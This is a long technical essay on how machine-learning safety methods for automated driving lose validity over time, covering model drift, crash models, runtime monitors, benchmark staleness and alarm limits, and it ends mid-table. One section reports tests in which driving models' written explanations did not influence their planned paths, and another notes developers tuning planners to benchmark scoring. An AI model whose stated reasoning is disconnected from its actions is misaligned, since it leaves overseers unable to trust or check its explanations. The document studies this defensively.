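*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) is an early systematic study of how models age. It tested four standard methods (a linear model, a random forest, gradient boosting and a small neural network) on each of 32 datasets from four industries, for a total of 128 combinations. The datasets covered flight delays at 15 American airports, waiting times at four hospital facilities, the prices of 11 shares, and the temperature and humidity in Basel.

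They trained each model on one year of data, up to a random date, and tested it on data from a random later date. They ran 20,000 such trials and measured

E_rel = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at the time of training

A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled, so the typical error has grown by about 41%.

Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the combinations. This is the percentage that got worse and doesn't measure how much worse they got, though people often quote it as if nearly all AI systems fail with age. The main text gives no threshold for counting a combination as degraded. The 128 combinations are also far from independent, since 15 of the 32 datasets are for airports and 11 are for shares. Some of the decline probably came from the methods themselves. Random forests and boosted trees normally can't predict a value above the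 highest one in their training data, so they will fail on any share whose price keeps rising.

How the models declined is more useful than the percentage. Some got worse gradually. Others worked well for about a year and then failed abruptly, although the researchers had chosen datasets without abrupt changes. In some cases the median error stayed low while the gap between good and bad predictions widened, which a check on the average would miss. Some models' errors rose and fell every 12 months. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year while the linear model stayed accurate, so a curve of declining accuracy applies only to the model it was measured on.

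The transport data in this study are flight delays, with no cameras, pedestrians or vehicle control. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how quickly a pedestrian detector loses accuracy, but they are a good reason to measure it.

### Traffic forecasts a year later

Declining accuracy is easiest to measure in traffic forecasting, of all areas of transport, because each forecast can be checked against actual traffic a few minutes later. In *Robust Traffic Forecasting against Spatial Shift over Years*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained forecasting models on data from Californian road sensors, then tested them on the following weeks and on the same sensors and dates one year later. The table gives the average error in predicted traffic flow for one widely used model, Graph WaveNet.

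| Dataset | Training period | Error in the same year | Error a year later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | September to November 2018 | 14.4 | 16.1 | 12% |
| PEMS04 | January to February 2018 | 18.5 | 33.2 | 79% |
| PEMS07 | May to August 2017 | 20.1 | 33.5 | 67% |
| PEMS08 | July to August 2016 | 14.6 | 34.9 | 140% |

Graph WaveNet lost accuracy more than ten times as fast on one set of roads as on another. The model learns how traffic at one sensor affects traffic at others, and those links seem to have changed. A simpler network that used only each sensor's own history stayed about as accurate as before, which suggests that the later year was not just harder to predict.

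The exact numbers warrant some caution because the training periods lasted only 7 to 14 weeks, and a model trained on a full year might lose accuracy more slowly. The published results also contain at least one mistake. For a model other than the one in the table, they list a root-mean-square error smaller than the mean absolute error, which is mathematically impossible.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on New York traffic speeds from spring 2019 and tested them on each summer from 2019 to 2022. Graph WaveNet's error was 42% higher in summer 2020 than in summer 2019, 55% higher in 2021 and 26% higher in 2022, so the model was more accurate after three years than after one. The pandemic presumably caused much of the increase, and the partial recovery in 2022 fits that explanation, but the data are not enough to separate the pandemic's effect from the model's ordinary ageing.

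Some models lose little accuracy over time. *Reconstructing hourly traffic on every street of a capital* (2026) describes a model that estimates traffic throughout Paris from a limited number of counters. The researchers stopped training it and gave it new counts from January to August 2026. Its relative error stayed within the range for the same months of 2022 to 2025, except in January and February, when it was slightly higher.

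One likely reason is that the model receives current counts from the rest of the network, so it doesn't have to rely on traffic levels from its training data. The test was also fairly easy, because it hid counters that were in the training data. The error at those counters was about 100 vehicles an hour, compared with 300 to 350 at counters outside the training data. Of the 1,579 counters, 203 no longer reported in 2026. If they stood on streets that the city had rebuilt, the test left out the places where the model was most likely to fail.

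### Temporal instability in crash models

Injury-severity models estimate how likely a crash is to injure someone seriously, given factors such as lighting, speed limit and age. Cities and road agencies use them to decide what to fix first. Researchers call it temporal instability when the effects of these factors change over time. *Temporal instability and the analysis of highway accident data* (Mannering, 2018) describes the problem and its consequences for the usual statistical methods. One suggested cause is that drivers' attitudes and experience change.

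The usual test fits one model to year A and another to year B, and then checks how much worse B's parameters explain A's crashes:

X² = −2 [LL(A's crashes, B's parameters) − LL(A's crashes, A's parameters)]

LL is the log-likelihood, a measure of fit. A large X² counts as evidence that the effects have changed.

Mannering, Alogaili and Balusu (2022), in *Addressing potentially missing relevant information on attitudes and other behavioral elements*, applied this test to 1,849 crashes in Kansas from 2013 to 2017 in which one vehicle hit one pedestrian. They fitted separate models for day and night in each year, made 40 comparisons, and rejected stability in all of them with at least 99.8% confidence.

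The original result overstates the evidence, because the test treats year B's parameters as exact when they are estimates from a small sample. If both years have similar numbers of crashes, X² will be about twice as large by chance as the test assumes. With a correction for this, the test would still reject stability at the 95% level in roughly 30 of the 40 comparisons. So the effects probably did change, but less uniformly than the original result suggests.

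Whether the models aged is less clear. Mannering and colleagues also used each year's model to predict the share of severe injuries in later years. The 2013 daytime model predicted a share of about 19% for 2014, but the actual share was 12%. However, older models did not predict worse than newer ones, as would be expected if the models were ageing. For 2017, the four-year-old model was wrong by 3.2 percentage points on average and the one-year-old model by 3.1. Each model was fitted to an average of only 185 crashes, so chance alone would move the share by three or four points from one year to the next. In this case, refitting the model every year would mostly have captured random variation.

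Other studies suggest that the instability is limited to certain factors or crashes:

- Dabbour, Haider and Diaa (2019), in *Using random-parameter and fixed-parameter ordered models to explore temporal stability*, found that curves, speeding, lighting and the ages of driver and vehicle mattered consistently. Six other factors, including seatbelts and weather, were statistically significant only in some years. (A factor can also lose significance because a year had fewer crashes.)
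- Islam and Mannering (2020), in *A temporal analysis of driver-injury severities in crashes*, found many stable effects in crashes without aggressive driving. Where drivers had been aggressive, only the effect of seatbelts was stable.
- Bhowmik, Pervaz and colleagues (2026), in *An exploratory latent segmentation approach to account for temporally shifting parameters*, compared American crashes from 2003, 2009 and 2015. The effects changed mainly in crashes with a low risk of injury and stayed stable in those with a high risk.
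- *Analysis of the Effect of Speed Limit Increases on Accident-Injury Severities* (2008) found no significant change on Indiana's interstates between 2004 and 2006, even where the speed limit had risen from 65 to 70 mph.

The number of crashes can change faster than the factors behind their severity. *A Systematic Unified Approach for Addressing Temporal Instability in Road Safety Analysis* (Shabab, Bhowmik and colleagues, 2024) gives crash figures for 1,611 zones around Orlando. The average zone had 17.6 crashes without injury in 2011 and 36.5 in 2019, so a forecast that assumed the 2011 rate would have predicted less than half the 2019 number.

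### Maps, vehicles and signs

Many automated cars rely on a high-definition map, which records lanes, kerbs, stop lines and traffic lights to within centimetres. Any one part of the map becomes wrong suddenly, when a road crew moves something, but across a whole city these errors add up to a fairly smooth decline in the map's accuracy.

Suppose 3% of road segments change each year in a way that matters to the car (the figures here are invented). If the company surveys the city once a year, about 1.5% of the map is out of date on average, so a car that crosses 200 segments an hour meets three wrong ones every hour. If the cars report mismatches and the company corrects the map within two days, a car meets a wrong segment about once in 30 hours. Reporting works only for changes that the cars notice. Most of the errors will be on streets with roadworks, so the error rate there will be higher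 than these averages.

A pedestrian or vehicle detector loses accuracy differently. It still recognises the kinds of road user it was trained on as well as before, but kinds it wasn't trained on become more common. If it misses 2% of familiar road users and 12% of people on a new type of scooter, its overall miss rate is 2.1% when scooters make up 1% of traffic and 3.0% when they make up 10%. The overall rate looks tolerable throughout, although the detector is six times as likely to miss a scooter rider as a familiar road user.

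Developers can withhold an existing vehicle type, such as cargo bikes, from the training data and count how many the detector misses. This gives a rough estimate of the 12% without photographs of next year's scooters, which don't exist yet. Developers then have to guess how quickly a new type will spread. According to the IEEE Spectrum essay, language models can't learn about something new until it appears often enough to enter their training data. The same delay applies to detecting new scooters, which puts their first riders at risk.

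Unfamiliar road signs cause the same problem as new vehicles. If a familiar sign changes meaning, that is concept drift, as with the ban on right turns, so someone has to track changes in traffic law.

### Calculating a review interval

Once the developers have a curve, they can work out when the error will become too large. If the error at release is E₀, the maximum tolerable error is E_max, the error grows by s per month, and a replacement takes L months to train, test and install, the review should begin after

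T = (E_max − E₀) / s − L

For example, a traffic control room might accept forecasts that are up to 25% less accurate than at release and need two months to replace the model. With the Californian results, and assuming a steady decline over the year, this gives

| Dataset | Months until the error is 25% higher | Months until the review should begin |
|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 24.4 | 22.4 |
| PEMS07 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
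| PEMS04 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| PEMS08 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

On the PEMS08 roads, the control room would have to start work on the next model almost as soon as it installed this one, so it would do better to find a model that loses accuracy more slowly. The assumption of a steady decline is also weak, because two measurements a year apart can't show what happened in between. If a new road opened in the second month, for example, most of the loss may have happened then.

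The same calculation applies to the pedestrian monitor. In its test, it failed to catch 6% of the pedestrians that the detector had missed, and the limit is 10%. Suppose older recordings from the same streets show that this share grows by 0.2 points a month on average, and by 0.35 points from the worst starting date. The monitor then reaches the limit after 20 months on the average curve, but after 11.4 months on the worst one, about two weeks before the claim expires. A safety claim should use the worst curve, so the company should bring the expiry date forward to early June 2027. If a replacement takes four months, the review has to begin by early February.

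Even this is optimistic, because the test included only 400 missed pedestrians. The true catch rate at release could have been 91% instead of 94%, and then even the average decline would use up the remaining margin in five months. A bigger initial test would therefore gain the company more time than anything it could do about the decline.

The curve also leaves out sudden changes unless the old recordings contain one. Suppose a scooter-rental scheme starts in October 2026 and the monitor's catch rate drops to 86% within days. The detector misses one pedestrian every 10,000 km, so the cars now have one miss without an alarm every 71,000 km, which exceeds the limit of one per 100,000 km. By the February review, a fleet of 200 cars will have driven about 7.2 million km and had around 100 misses without an alarm, compared with 72 allowed by the limit and 43 expected at the original catch rate.

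More frequent reviews shorten the delay but don't remove it. The company should also use the assumption register to list events that end the interval early, such as a new rental scheme, a change in traffic law or a lockdown. Drift alarms in service can catch some events that nobody listed.

### Retraining and its risks

When a method becomes less accurate, the smallest fix is recalibration, which adjusts the model's output without changing the model itself. If a crash model predicts twice as many severe injuries as occur, the agency can scale its predictions down. This takes little data and is unlikely to cause new problems. It can't help when the model ranks risks in the wrong order, for instance because its training data included no scooters. Recalibrating too often can also make predictions worse. In Kansas, the share of daytime injuries that were severe fell from 20% in 2013 to 12% in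 2014, then returned to 19% in 2015. An agency that had adjusted its model to the 2014 figure would have been further off in 2015 than one that had made no adjustment.

Retraining on newer data can teach the model about the scooter, but the developers have to decide how much old data to keep. *Incorporating Long-term Data in Training Short-term Traffic Prediction Model* (2024) describes a bike-sharing system that kept opening stations, so patterns from earlier years no longer fitted. But discarding old data is also risky. If a city has a severe ice storm once every three years on average, there is a 72% chance that the last 12 months contain none, in which case a model trained only on those months will have no examples of ice storms to learn from.

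In continual learning, the model updates itself in small steps as new data arrive. It can adapt quickly, but neural networks tend to lose old abilities as they learn new ones (catastrophic forgetting). Each step also produces a slightly different, untested model. Vela and colleagues note that high-risk fields such as healthcare have preferred to avoid automatic retraining for reasons like these. That caution seems right for road safety methods too. Continual learning suits traffic forecasters better, because their errors show up within minutes and a bad forecast seldom hurts anyone directly.

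Any retrained model can also get worse on some cases even when its average improves. Suppose the new monitor catches 380 of the 400 missed pedestrians in the old test, compared with 376 before. It may catch 12 that the old monitor didn't and miss 8 that the old one caught. If those 8 are all wheelchair users, the company shouldn't release it. The developers need to compare the two versions case by case, on recent recordings and on a fixed collection of older and rarer situations. They should accept the new version only if it improves on the recent recordings without getting worse on the fixed collection. SimLingo's extra training improved driving on one set of routes and worsened it on another, which is why both tests are necessary.

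Some researchers try to build models that need less retraining. Wang and colleagues trained several versions of the links between sensors, each for a different part of the day, which the model combines to suit new conditions. On PEMS08, this cut Graph WaveNet's error a year later from 34.9 to 17.1, close to the original 14.6. In New York, it reduced the error by only 4% to 5%, so it helped little with the changes of 2020 to 2022.

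Shabab and colleagues instead let the effect of each factor in their crash model change along a series of straight lines, which they can extend into future years. This is sensible as long as the trend continues, but the rise in serious-injury crashes in their Orlando data did not. The average per zone rose from 0.87 in 2011 to 1.97 in 2015. A straight line through those two points would reach 3.07 by 2019, but the actual average that year was 1.28.

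## Checking whether a method still fits the AI systems being deployed

The pedestrian monitor could become useless even if traffic never changed. Suppose the company replaces its driving software with a single network that turns camera images directly into a path. The claim about the monitor begins "When version 4.2 of the detector misses a pedestrian". The new software has no detector whose misses could be counted, so the 90% catch rate no longer means anything. If one team was still building the monitor while another built the new network, the monitor would be obsolete before it was deployed.

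### From separate stages to one model

In staged driving software, one program lists the objects around the car, another predicts their movements and a third plans a path. A monitor can read the results that each program passes to the next. Developers train an end-to-end model as a single system that turns sensor data into a path. A vision-language-action model is an end-to-end model built on a network that was also trained on text, so it can produce a written explanation along with its path.

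The change is less complete than these names suggest. Early end-to-end models often produced only a path, but according to *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026), recent ones increasingly produce detections, tracks and maps as well. However, the detections may not determine what the car does. In the Fail2Drive tests, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to continue at full speed. Engineers can check whether detections affect the path by deleting a detected pedestrian and running the planner again. If the path never changes, a monitor that checks the detections is checking an output that the planner doesn't use.

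### What three monitors lose

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the rule on safe following distances, needs the position and speed of the car in front. If the driving model doesn't supply them, the formula is still correct but nobody can apply it.

The box monitor from the runway tests stores the range of a network's internal values during correct detections. An end-to-end planner may have no detections to mark as correct, and usually more than one path is correct.

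SMIRK's safety cage compares each camera image with the training data. Vision-language models are trained on images and text from across the web, and a company that buys one normally doesn't receive that data, so it can't make the same comparison. The company could instead compare new images with its own test recordings, which would at least show whether it has tested the car in similar conditions.

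Developers can restore the missing positions by giving the monitor its own perception. *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) did this for three end-to-end models. It uses a separate camera network to locate nearby road users, projects their movements three seconds ahead and checks whether the planned path leads to a collision. If enough recent checks indicate danger, a rule-based driver takes over until the model's plans are safe again. The table shows the share of 220 short CARLA routes that each model completed without a violation. In the last column, Argus received exact positions from the simulator.

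| Driving model | Alone | With Argus | With Argus and exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% |

Argus more than doubled every success rate, but the cars still failed most of the routes. On 20 longer routes, no version completed even one. Errors in the monitor's own perception cost an average of eight percentage points on the short routes. (The paper reports four, but that figure includes the long routes, where every version scored zero.)

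Argus also has a safety proof, but the proof assumes accurate perception, which is the part the researchers had to add. They set the rule-based driver to brake at 20 m/s², about twice what an ordinary car can manage, so a company would have to change the settings for a real road.

Taking the positions from the driving model requires less computation. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) does this with TransFuser++, which produces detections and lane estimates but wasn't designed to share them. A safety layer that relied only on these would miss everyone the model missed.

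Some monitors can work without the positions of other people. The best one that Advani and colleagues trained to predict VAD's failures used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. Adding the planner's internal features did not improve it (the AUROC was 89.0% with them and 90.0% without). A company that switched to a new model would have to retrain such a monitor but probably not redesign it, because almost any planner has these inputs. However, they don't include the positions of other people, and the monitor was much worse at predicting near misses.

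### Monitors that read the model's explanation

A vision-language-action model might output the explanation "slowing for the cyclist" along with its planned path, and a monitor could check that explanation against the scene. This check is useful only if the path depends on the explanation.

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models, ten of them built for driving, what influenced the car in recorded scenes. They found almost no correlation (−0.1) between a model's share of correct answers and the error in its planned paths. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5, so this result is weak. They also replaced the models' reasoning with text that called for different behaviour. Alpamayo-1.5's planned path never changed, and OpenREAD's never changed when it was given the images. This test is more direct, but they ran it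 on a single scene.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found a similar disconnect in training. The researchers trained a planner on a model's own written reasoning, but its performance still dropped sharply when they removed other information it received as text. A company should not count its model's explanation as safety evidence until it has run the replacement test on that model in many scenes.

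Another proposal is to run a vision-language model outside the planner as a safety layer, because its general knowledge may help it interpret a situation in context (*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*, 2026). *Seeing Is Not Steering* (Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this, using unusually careful controls. The model lists facts about the scene, such as "red light" and the distance to the stop line. Fixed rules then remove any candidate path that contradicts those facts, so an auditor can trace every intervention to a stated fact, and the planner picks its highest-ranked path from the rest.

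On navhard, a difficult test set, the rules raised the planner's score from 41.2 to 43.6 out of 100. But where the rules changed the planner's path, its first choice may have been so poor that any other path would have helped. To test this, the researchers switched to the planner's next-best path in the same situations without consulting any facts. The rules beat this control by 2.0 points (95% interval −0.1 to 4.2). With exact facts from maps and annotations, they beat the corresponding control by 3.6 points, and the interval excluded zero.

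The facts were often wrong. The language model missed about a third of red lights in real images, and the simulator confirmed the stated reason for only 40% of the interventions. Further training made several kinds of fact more accurate, but the improvement from using the check, compared with no check, fell from 2.4 points to 1.2. A traceable reason is still valuable in a safety case, but the company has to show separately that the reasons are usually correct.

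### How long research, standards and vehicles take

Researchers often test safety methods on driving software that is already old. *Argus* (November 2025) describes TCP, from 2022, and UniAD and VAD, from 2023, as state of the art. *EvoEye* (2026) tests a self-updating monitor on Apollo, driving software with separate stages. That is no problem for a company whose cars still use staged software, but the results may not carry over to a company that no longer uses it.

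Public bodies take time too. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) resulted from a meeting in January 2023. The table compares these delays with others. The measured figures come from publication or approval dates, and the estimates are typical values, though actual delays vary widely between companies.

| Process | Example | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
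| New model generation | NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1 (March 2025) to Cosmos-Reason2 (2025) | At most 9 months | Measured |
| Research on a safety method | Driving models of 2022 and 2023 to the Argus paper | 2 to 3 years | Measured |
| Advice to governments | International Transport Forum meeting to report | About 2 years | Measured |
| Revision of a standard | ISO 26262, first edition (2011) to second (2018) | 7 years | Measured |
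| Revision of a standard | UL 4600, first edition (2020) to third (2023) | 3 years for two revisions | Measured |
| Rule to first type approval | UN rule on automated lane keeping (June 2020) to approval of a Mercedes system (December 2021) | 18 months | Measured |
| Vehicle development | Concept to start of sales | 3 to 5 years | Estimate |
| Vehicle life | Sale to scrapping | 15 years or more | Estimate |

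The type-approval figure includes the manufacturer's own preparation, so the authority's share was shorter.

If a carmaker takes four years to bring a vehicle from first concept to first sale, and a new generation of AI models appears every nine months, about five generations appear in that time. The carmaker can keep the model it tested, and the safety methods for that model then still fit. Problems start when the driving team adopts a newer model while the safety team's plan is still written for the old one.

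Following a published standard doesn't fully protect the company either. Nolte and colleagues point out that product laws typically require manufacturers to follow the current state of the art, which can include research and industry practice as well as standards.

### How benchmarks go stale

A benchmark stops being useful for comparisons when most scores are close to the maximum. On navtest, the standard test set for the NAVSIM benchmark, the published results that Jain and colleagues list range from 83.6 to 91.0. The planner that scored 41.2 on navhard scored 87.9 on navtest, which contains few situations that the planner can't handle. It caused a serious failure, such as a collision or running a red light, in about 3% of navtest's scenes and about 29% of navhard's simulated situations.

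A high average can also hide the failures that matter most. *DriveSafer* (2026) reports a score of 90.3 on an earlier NAVSIM measure and 48% fewer scenes with a score of zero. An average of 90.3 could come from a planner that never scores zero, or from one that scores zero in 9.7% of scenes and 100 in the rest. Developers should also report how many scenes score zero.

The scoring software changes too. On 29 September 2025, NAVSIM's maintainers released a correction that raised scores by 2 to 7 points. A five-point gap between two planners may exist only because they were scored with different versions. A safety case should record the software version along with the score.

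Developers also adapt their systems to the scoring rules. The released version of Drive-JEPA, the planner in Jain and colleagues' experiments, runs the benchmark's own comfort check while it plans. This raised its navtest score from 87.9 to 90.8 and its navhard score from 41.2 to 43.5. The ride became smoother, but the share of navhard's simulated situations with a serious failure rose from 28.6% to 30.9%.

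Test scenes can also end up in training data. Chembu and colleagues built their benchmark from 850 nuScenes scenes, and 700 of those are in the training data of any model trained on nuScenes in the usual way. They wrote new questions, so the answers had not leaked, but the path errors they measured on the original scenes may be smaller than they would be on unseen scenes. For models trained on data from the web, outsiders usually can't find out which scenes were included.

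To check for this, a company can record new scenes of the same kind every year and compare its model's scores on the old and new sets. As with a held-out city, the new scenes may be harder, so the company also needs to test a model trained on neither set. If that model does equally well on both, the drop in the company's model's score probably comes from leaked scenes. The International Transport Forum warns that manufacturers may tune their cars to known scenarios, and recommends that authorities keep updating and randomising the scenarios. Those changes make results from different years harder to compare, so it would help to keep some scenarios fixed but secret.

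New sensors can make even a secret test set useless. The nuScenes cars had six cameras and one lidar. If a company's next car has eight cameras in other positions, the recordings don't contain what the extra cameras would have seen. The company can switch those cameras off for the test, but then it isn't testing the car as sold. If it generates the missing images instead, it has to check them against real ones.

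### What ages slowly and what ages fast

Nolte and colleagues separate the risks of open traffic from those specific to learned models, which is a fairly good guide to which hazards will last. A child can run out from behind a van whatever software is driving, so that entry in a hazard list stays valid for decades. The list still needs additions, because a model that reads text, for example, might mistake an advertisement for an instruction, which a detector that only recognises shapes could not do.

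The physical formula for stopping distance also stays valid, although the company has to measure braking rates again for new tyres and vehicles. The 3/N rule applies to any system that stays unchanged during the test. Experts at the seminar that Troubitsyna and colleagues describe thought it unlikely that anyone could formally model a whole neural network, but they saw a role for formal methods in monitors and in the safety layers around a network. A company can reuse a proof about a monitor or safety layer with a new driving model if the inputs the proof assumes still exist.

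Thresholds go out of date quickly because developers set them for one model's scores. A new model may give 0.9 to answers that the old one gave 0.7, so the same threshold produces far fewer alarms. Trained detectors depend on particular cameras and sometimes on a particular layer of a network. Test sets become less useful when models score close to the maximum, test data leaks or sensors change, even if developers are not given access to the sets.

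It therefore makes sense to keep the lasting parts (the hazard list, the physical limits and the required error rates) in one document and the thresholds in another. A new model should then mostly affect the thresholds. Troubitsyna and colleagues also report calls for safety cases that software can partly evaluate, so that they keep pace with quick releases and engineers can see which evidence a change affects. Such software is hard to build because safety cases have no standard structure yet.

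### A technology review

The company can check for these problems on a schedule. Suppose a new model generation appears every nine months, and the company needs four months to re-examine and adapt a monitor. It then has to notice each change within five months to finish before the next generation arrives. A review every three months leaves some margin.

One engineer from the safety team and one from the driving team could do most of the work in a few days. They should start with the release plans of their own driving team and suppliers, which will reveal a lost input sooner than any paper. Next, they should search for:

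- papers that cite the safety method or its benchmark, with extra searches for "failure" and "shortcut" because good results are easier to find than bad ones
- corrections to the benchmarks and scoring software that the safety case relies on
- new editions and drafts of standards, and announcements from regulators
- recalls and investigations at companies with similar technology

Reviewers should record the date, the search terms and the findings they rejected, so that the next reviewers can see what changed. The company should also decide in advance what it will do in response to each kind of finding.

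| Finding | Re-examination | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The next software version drops an input that a monitor uses, or the path no longer depends on it | Test the monitor again before release | Head of safety, who can block the release |
| An independent test shows the method failing on similar software | Repeat the test on the company's own system within a month | Head of safety |
| Maintainers correct a benchmark | Recalculate every affected score in the safety case | Engineer responsible for that evidence |
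| A standard or law changes | List the gaps and set a date for closing each one | Head of safety, with legal advice |
| A new method does better in one paper | Try it on recordings, then in silent running | Monitor team |

A single paper can justify starting a test, but it rarely justifies changing a car. The head of safety should not report to the person responsible for the release date. The driving team should also have to announce architecture changes before training starts, because a safety team that learns about them at release has no time to respond.

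### New methods or familiar ones

The best reason to adopt new methods quickly is that many older ones were designed for things that no longer exist in the systems being deployed. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews several ways of using language models in driving and finds that none has a safety guarantee built into its structure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the public evidence for end-to-end systems is mostly benchmark scores, and predicts that practical systems will need runtime checks around the learned planner. A company that waits for a standard to describe those checks might wait seven years, though one such check, Argus, has already roughly halved the collisions per kilometre of the end-to-end system VAD in simulation.

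On the other hand, engineers know how the older methods fail. They can calculate what happens to a following-distance rule if the car in front brakes harder than expected. For most of the new methods, the evidence comes from one research group, a few driving models and a simulator. Such evidence can be fragile. For example, much of the fact check's gain might have come from changing the path for any reason at all.

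Using both monitors at once can exceed the limit of one false alarm every ten hours, even if each monitor meets it alone. In silent running, the company's monitor gave a false alarm every 13 hours. If a new monitor gives one every 30 hours, and their false alarms rarely coincide, the car will have one about every nine hours.

The company can avoid this by running the new monitor in the background alongside the old one until it has collected enough misses to compare them. The old monitor should stay in control during that time, provided it still receives its inputs and the car's path still depends on them. If either condition fails, the old monitor's long record no longer applies to the car. The company should then either keep the new driving model off the road until it has a monitor that works with it, or show that the car is safe enough without one.

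## Monitoring, review and revalidation after deployment

In the scooter example, the company's cars had about 100 unflagged misses before the February review. The company can shorten the delay by reviewing its evidence continuously. It chooses indicators for the assumptions in its safety case and sets an alarm limit for each indicator. After an alarm, it investigates, restricts the cars or repairs the fault, repeats the affected tests and updates the safety argument. It then repeats the process using the updated argument.

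### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a limit, attached to a specific claim in the safety case. A value beyond the limit is evidence that the claim is false. UL 4600 has a chapter on these indicators, and its principal author, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, stresses the link to a claim. The number of unflagged misses per 100,000 km is a safety performance indicator, but average trip time is not, because no safety claim depends on it.

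That number is hard to obtain because the detector and the monitor both missed these people, and the car logged nothing. The company can search for them afterwards by running a larger, slower network on the day's recordings. A person whom the detector missed at 50 metres is usually easy to see at ten, so the network can find the person at close range and trace them back through the recording. Reviewers still have to check a random sample, since the larger network makes mistakes too.

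Crashes are easier to count but too rare to give an early warning. The company's 200 cars drive about 260,000 miles a week. At Waymo's average rate, they would have an injury crash about every six weeks, so the company could take most of a year to notice even a doubling of that rate. More frequent events, such as hard braking, provide information sooner but can be misleading. If the detector starts to miss scooter riders, the cars brake for fewer of them, so hard braking falls even though the danger has risen. The company should check on old data that such an indicator rises with the danger before relying on it.

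Some indicators measure an assumption directly, such as how often a pedestrian is in the car's path, and can show a change before anyone is hurt.

### Continuously updated safety cases

Denney, Pai and Habli proposed linking safety arguments to operating data in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (2015), using an example from aviation. In the company's safety case, an alarm about the detector's miss rate would mark the claim about unflagged misses as doubtful, along with every claim that depends on it. Software can mark the claims, but someone with authority over the fleet has to decide what the cars may still do.

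Published examples of such arguments reveal more about their structure than about whether they still hold. The self-driving truck company Aurora released its safety case framework in 2021, and one of its main claims is that the company continuously improves its system. Waymo's *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023) likewise requires the company to keep confirming after release that a car is safe enough. Neither document gives current indicator values with their alarm limits, so outsiders can't use them to check whether the claims are still true. Waymo's regularly updated crash rates are closer to a live indicator, but the company doesn't publish the crash rate that would make it stop its cars.

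Each edition of a safety case should record the software version, the alarms since the last edition and the reasons for each decision. It should also keep the baseline fixed. If the rate of an event grows by 5% a month, it rises by 80% in a year, but engineers who compare each month only with the month before will probably never see an alarm.

### Setting alarm limits

Suppose a larger fleet drives a million miles a week, and its cars make an emergency stop for no good reason twice per million miles on average. If these events are independent, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution:

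P(k events) = e⁻² · 2ᵏ / k!

The probabilities of zero to five events add up to 98.3%, which leaves about 1.7% for six or more. An engineer who watches only this indicator and treats six or more events as an alarm will get a false alarm about once every 60 weeks. A team that checks 50 such indicators every week will average 50 × 0.0166 = 0.83 false alarms a week, or about 43 a year.

The team can base the limit on the number of alarms it has time to investigate. If it has time for one false alarm every 13 weeks, during which it makes 13 × 50 = 650 checks, the probability of a false alarm on each check can be at most 1/650, or 0.15%. A limit of eight events meets this, with a probability of 0.11%. However, a higher limit also delays real alarms.

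| Weekly alarm limit | False alarms a year from 50 indicators | Average wait if the rate doubles | Average wait if the rate triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 events | 43 | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 7 events | 12 | 9 weeks | 3 weeks |
| 8 events | 3 | 20 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 9 events | 0.6 | 47 weeks | 7 weeks |

Adding up four weeks at a time is a better compromise. The normal total is eight, and a limit of 17 gives between two and three false alarms a year across all 50 indicators. If the rate doubles, each four-week total has a 43% chance of reaching the limit, and the average wait is about nine weeks instead of 20. The team can also keep a weekly limit of nine, which adds less than one false alarm a year and catches a sudden large increase sooner.

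A running total, known as a CUSUM chart, also detects small, lasting increases. Each week the team adds the number of events minus three, and never lets the total fall below zero. Weekly counts of 5, 4, 5, 4 and 5 bring the total to 8, although no single week reached six. The team can find a suitable limit by simulating how often a stable rate would produce such a total.

The limits depend on mileage. If the fleet grows to two million miles a week, four events a week are expected, and six or more will occur in 21% of weeks even if the cars are as safe as before. The baseline may also be wrong. If the team estimated it from six events in three million miles, the true rate could be from about 0.7 to 4.4 events per million miles. If the true rate is three, a limit of six would give a false alarm in 8% of weeks for a fleet driving one million miles a week.

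Events also come in clusters. One snowstorm can cause a dozen unnecessary stops in an afternoon, and the Poisson formula underestimates how often such clusters occur. The team can reduce the problem by comparing snowy weeks with earlier snowy weeks.

The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Safety Management Manual* (2013 edition) sets a rule for alarms of this kind. An alarm is raised when one value exceeds the average by more than three standard deviations, two successive values exceed it by more than two, or three successive values exceed it by more than one. For an indicator that averages two events, these limits correspond to seven, five and four events. Fifty such indicators checked weekly would give between 12 and 27 false alarms a year, so the rule seems better suited to a few indicators checked monthly.

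Statistical limits apply only to events that a fleet normally has. If a car hits a child, the company should investigate that crash regardless of the weekly crash count.

The company with the scooter problem normally has about ten unflagged misses across its cars every four weeks, rising to about 24 after the rental scheme starts. With an alarm limit of 20, it would notice the increase after an average of about five weeks and 30 unflagged misses, provided its reviewers find every one.

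### From an alarm to a repair

When the rate of missed detections rises, investigators should check the data before the cars, because a logging update may count one event twice or the mileage from one depot may be missing. If the increase is real, they can split the events by street, time, software version and type of road user. If half the people missed were on scooters but scooter riders make up only 5% of encounters, the cause is probably poor detection of scooter riders.

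While it investigates the cause, the company can keep its cars off the affected streets or lower their speed. But a restriction also affects the indicators. Once the cars avoid the streets with rental scooters, the number of misses will return to normal even though the fault is still in the software. The company therefore has to test the repair on recordings with scooters and on a track before it lifts the restriction.

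Confirming a repair also takes a lot of driving. Suppose the rate of unnecessary stops in the larger fleet had doubled from two to four per million miles. If the repaired cars have six such stops in the next three million miles, the 95% upper limit on their rate is 3.9 per million, just low enough to rule out the unrepaired rate of four.

### Deciding which tests to repeat

Before an update, engineers carry out a change-impact analysis. They list every component that depends, directly or indirectly, on the output of the changed part, until they reach the claims in the safety case. They can then see which evidence came from the old version. Regression tests check that behaviour which worked before still works. The table shows how the company might choose its tests.

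| Change | What it could affect | Tests before release |
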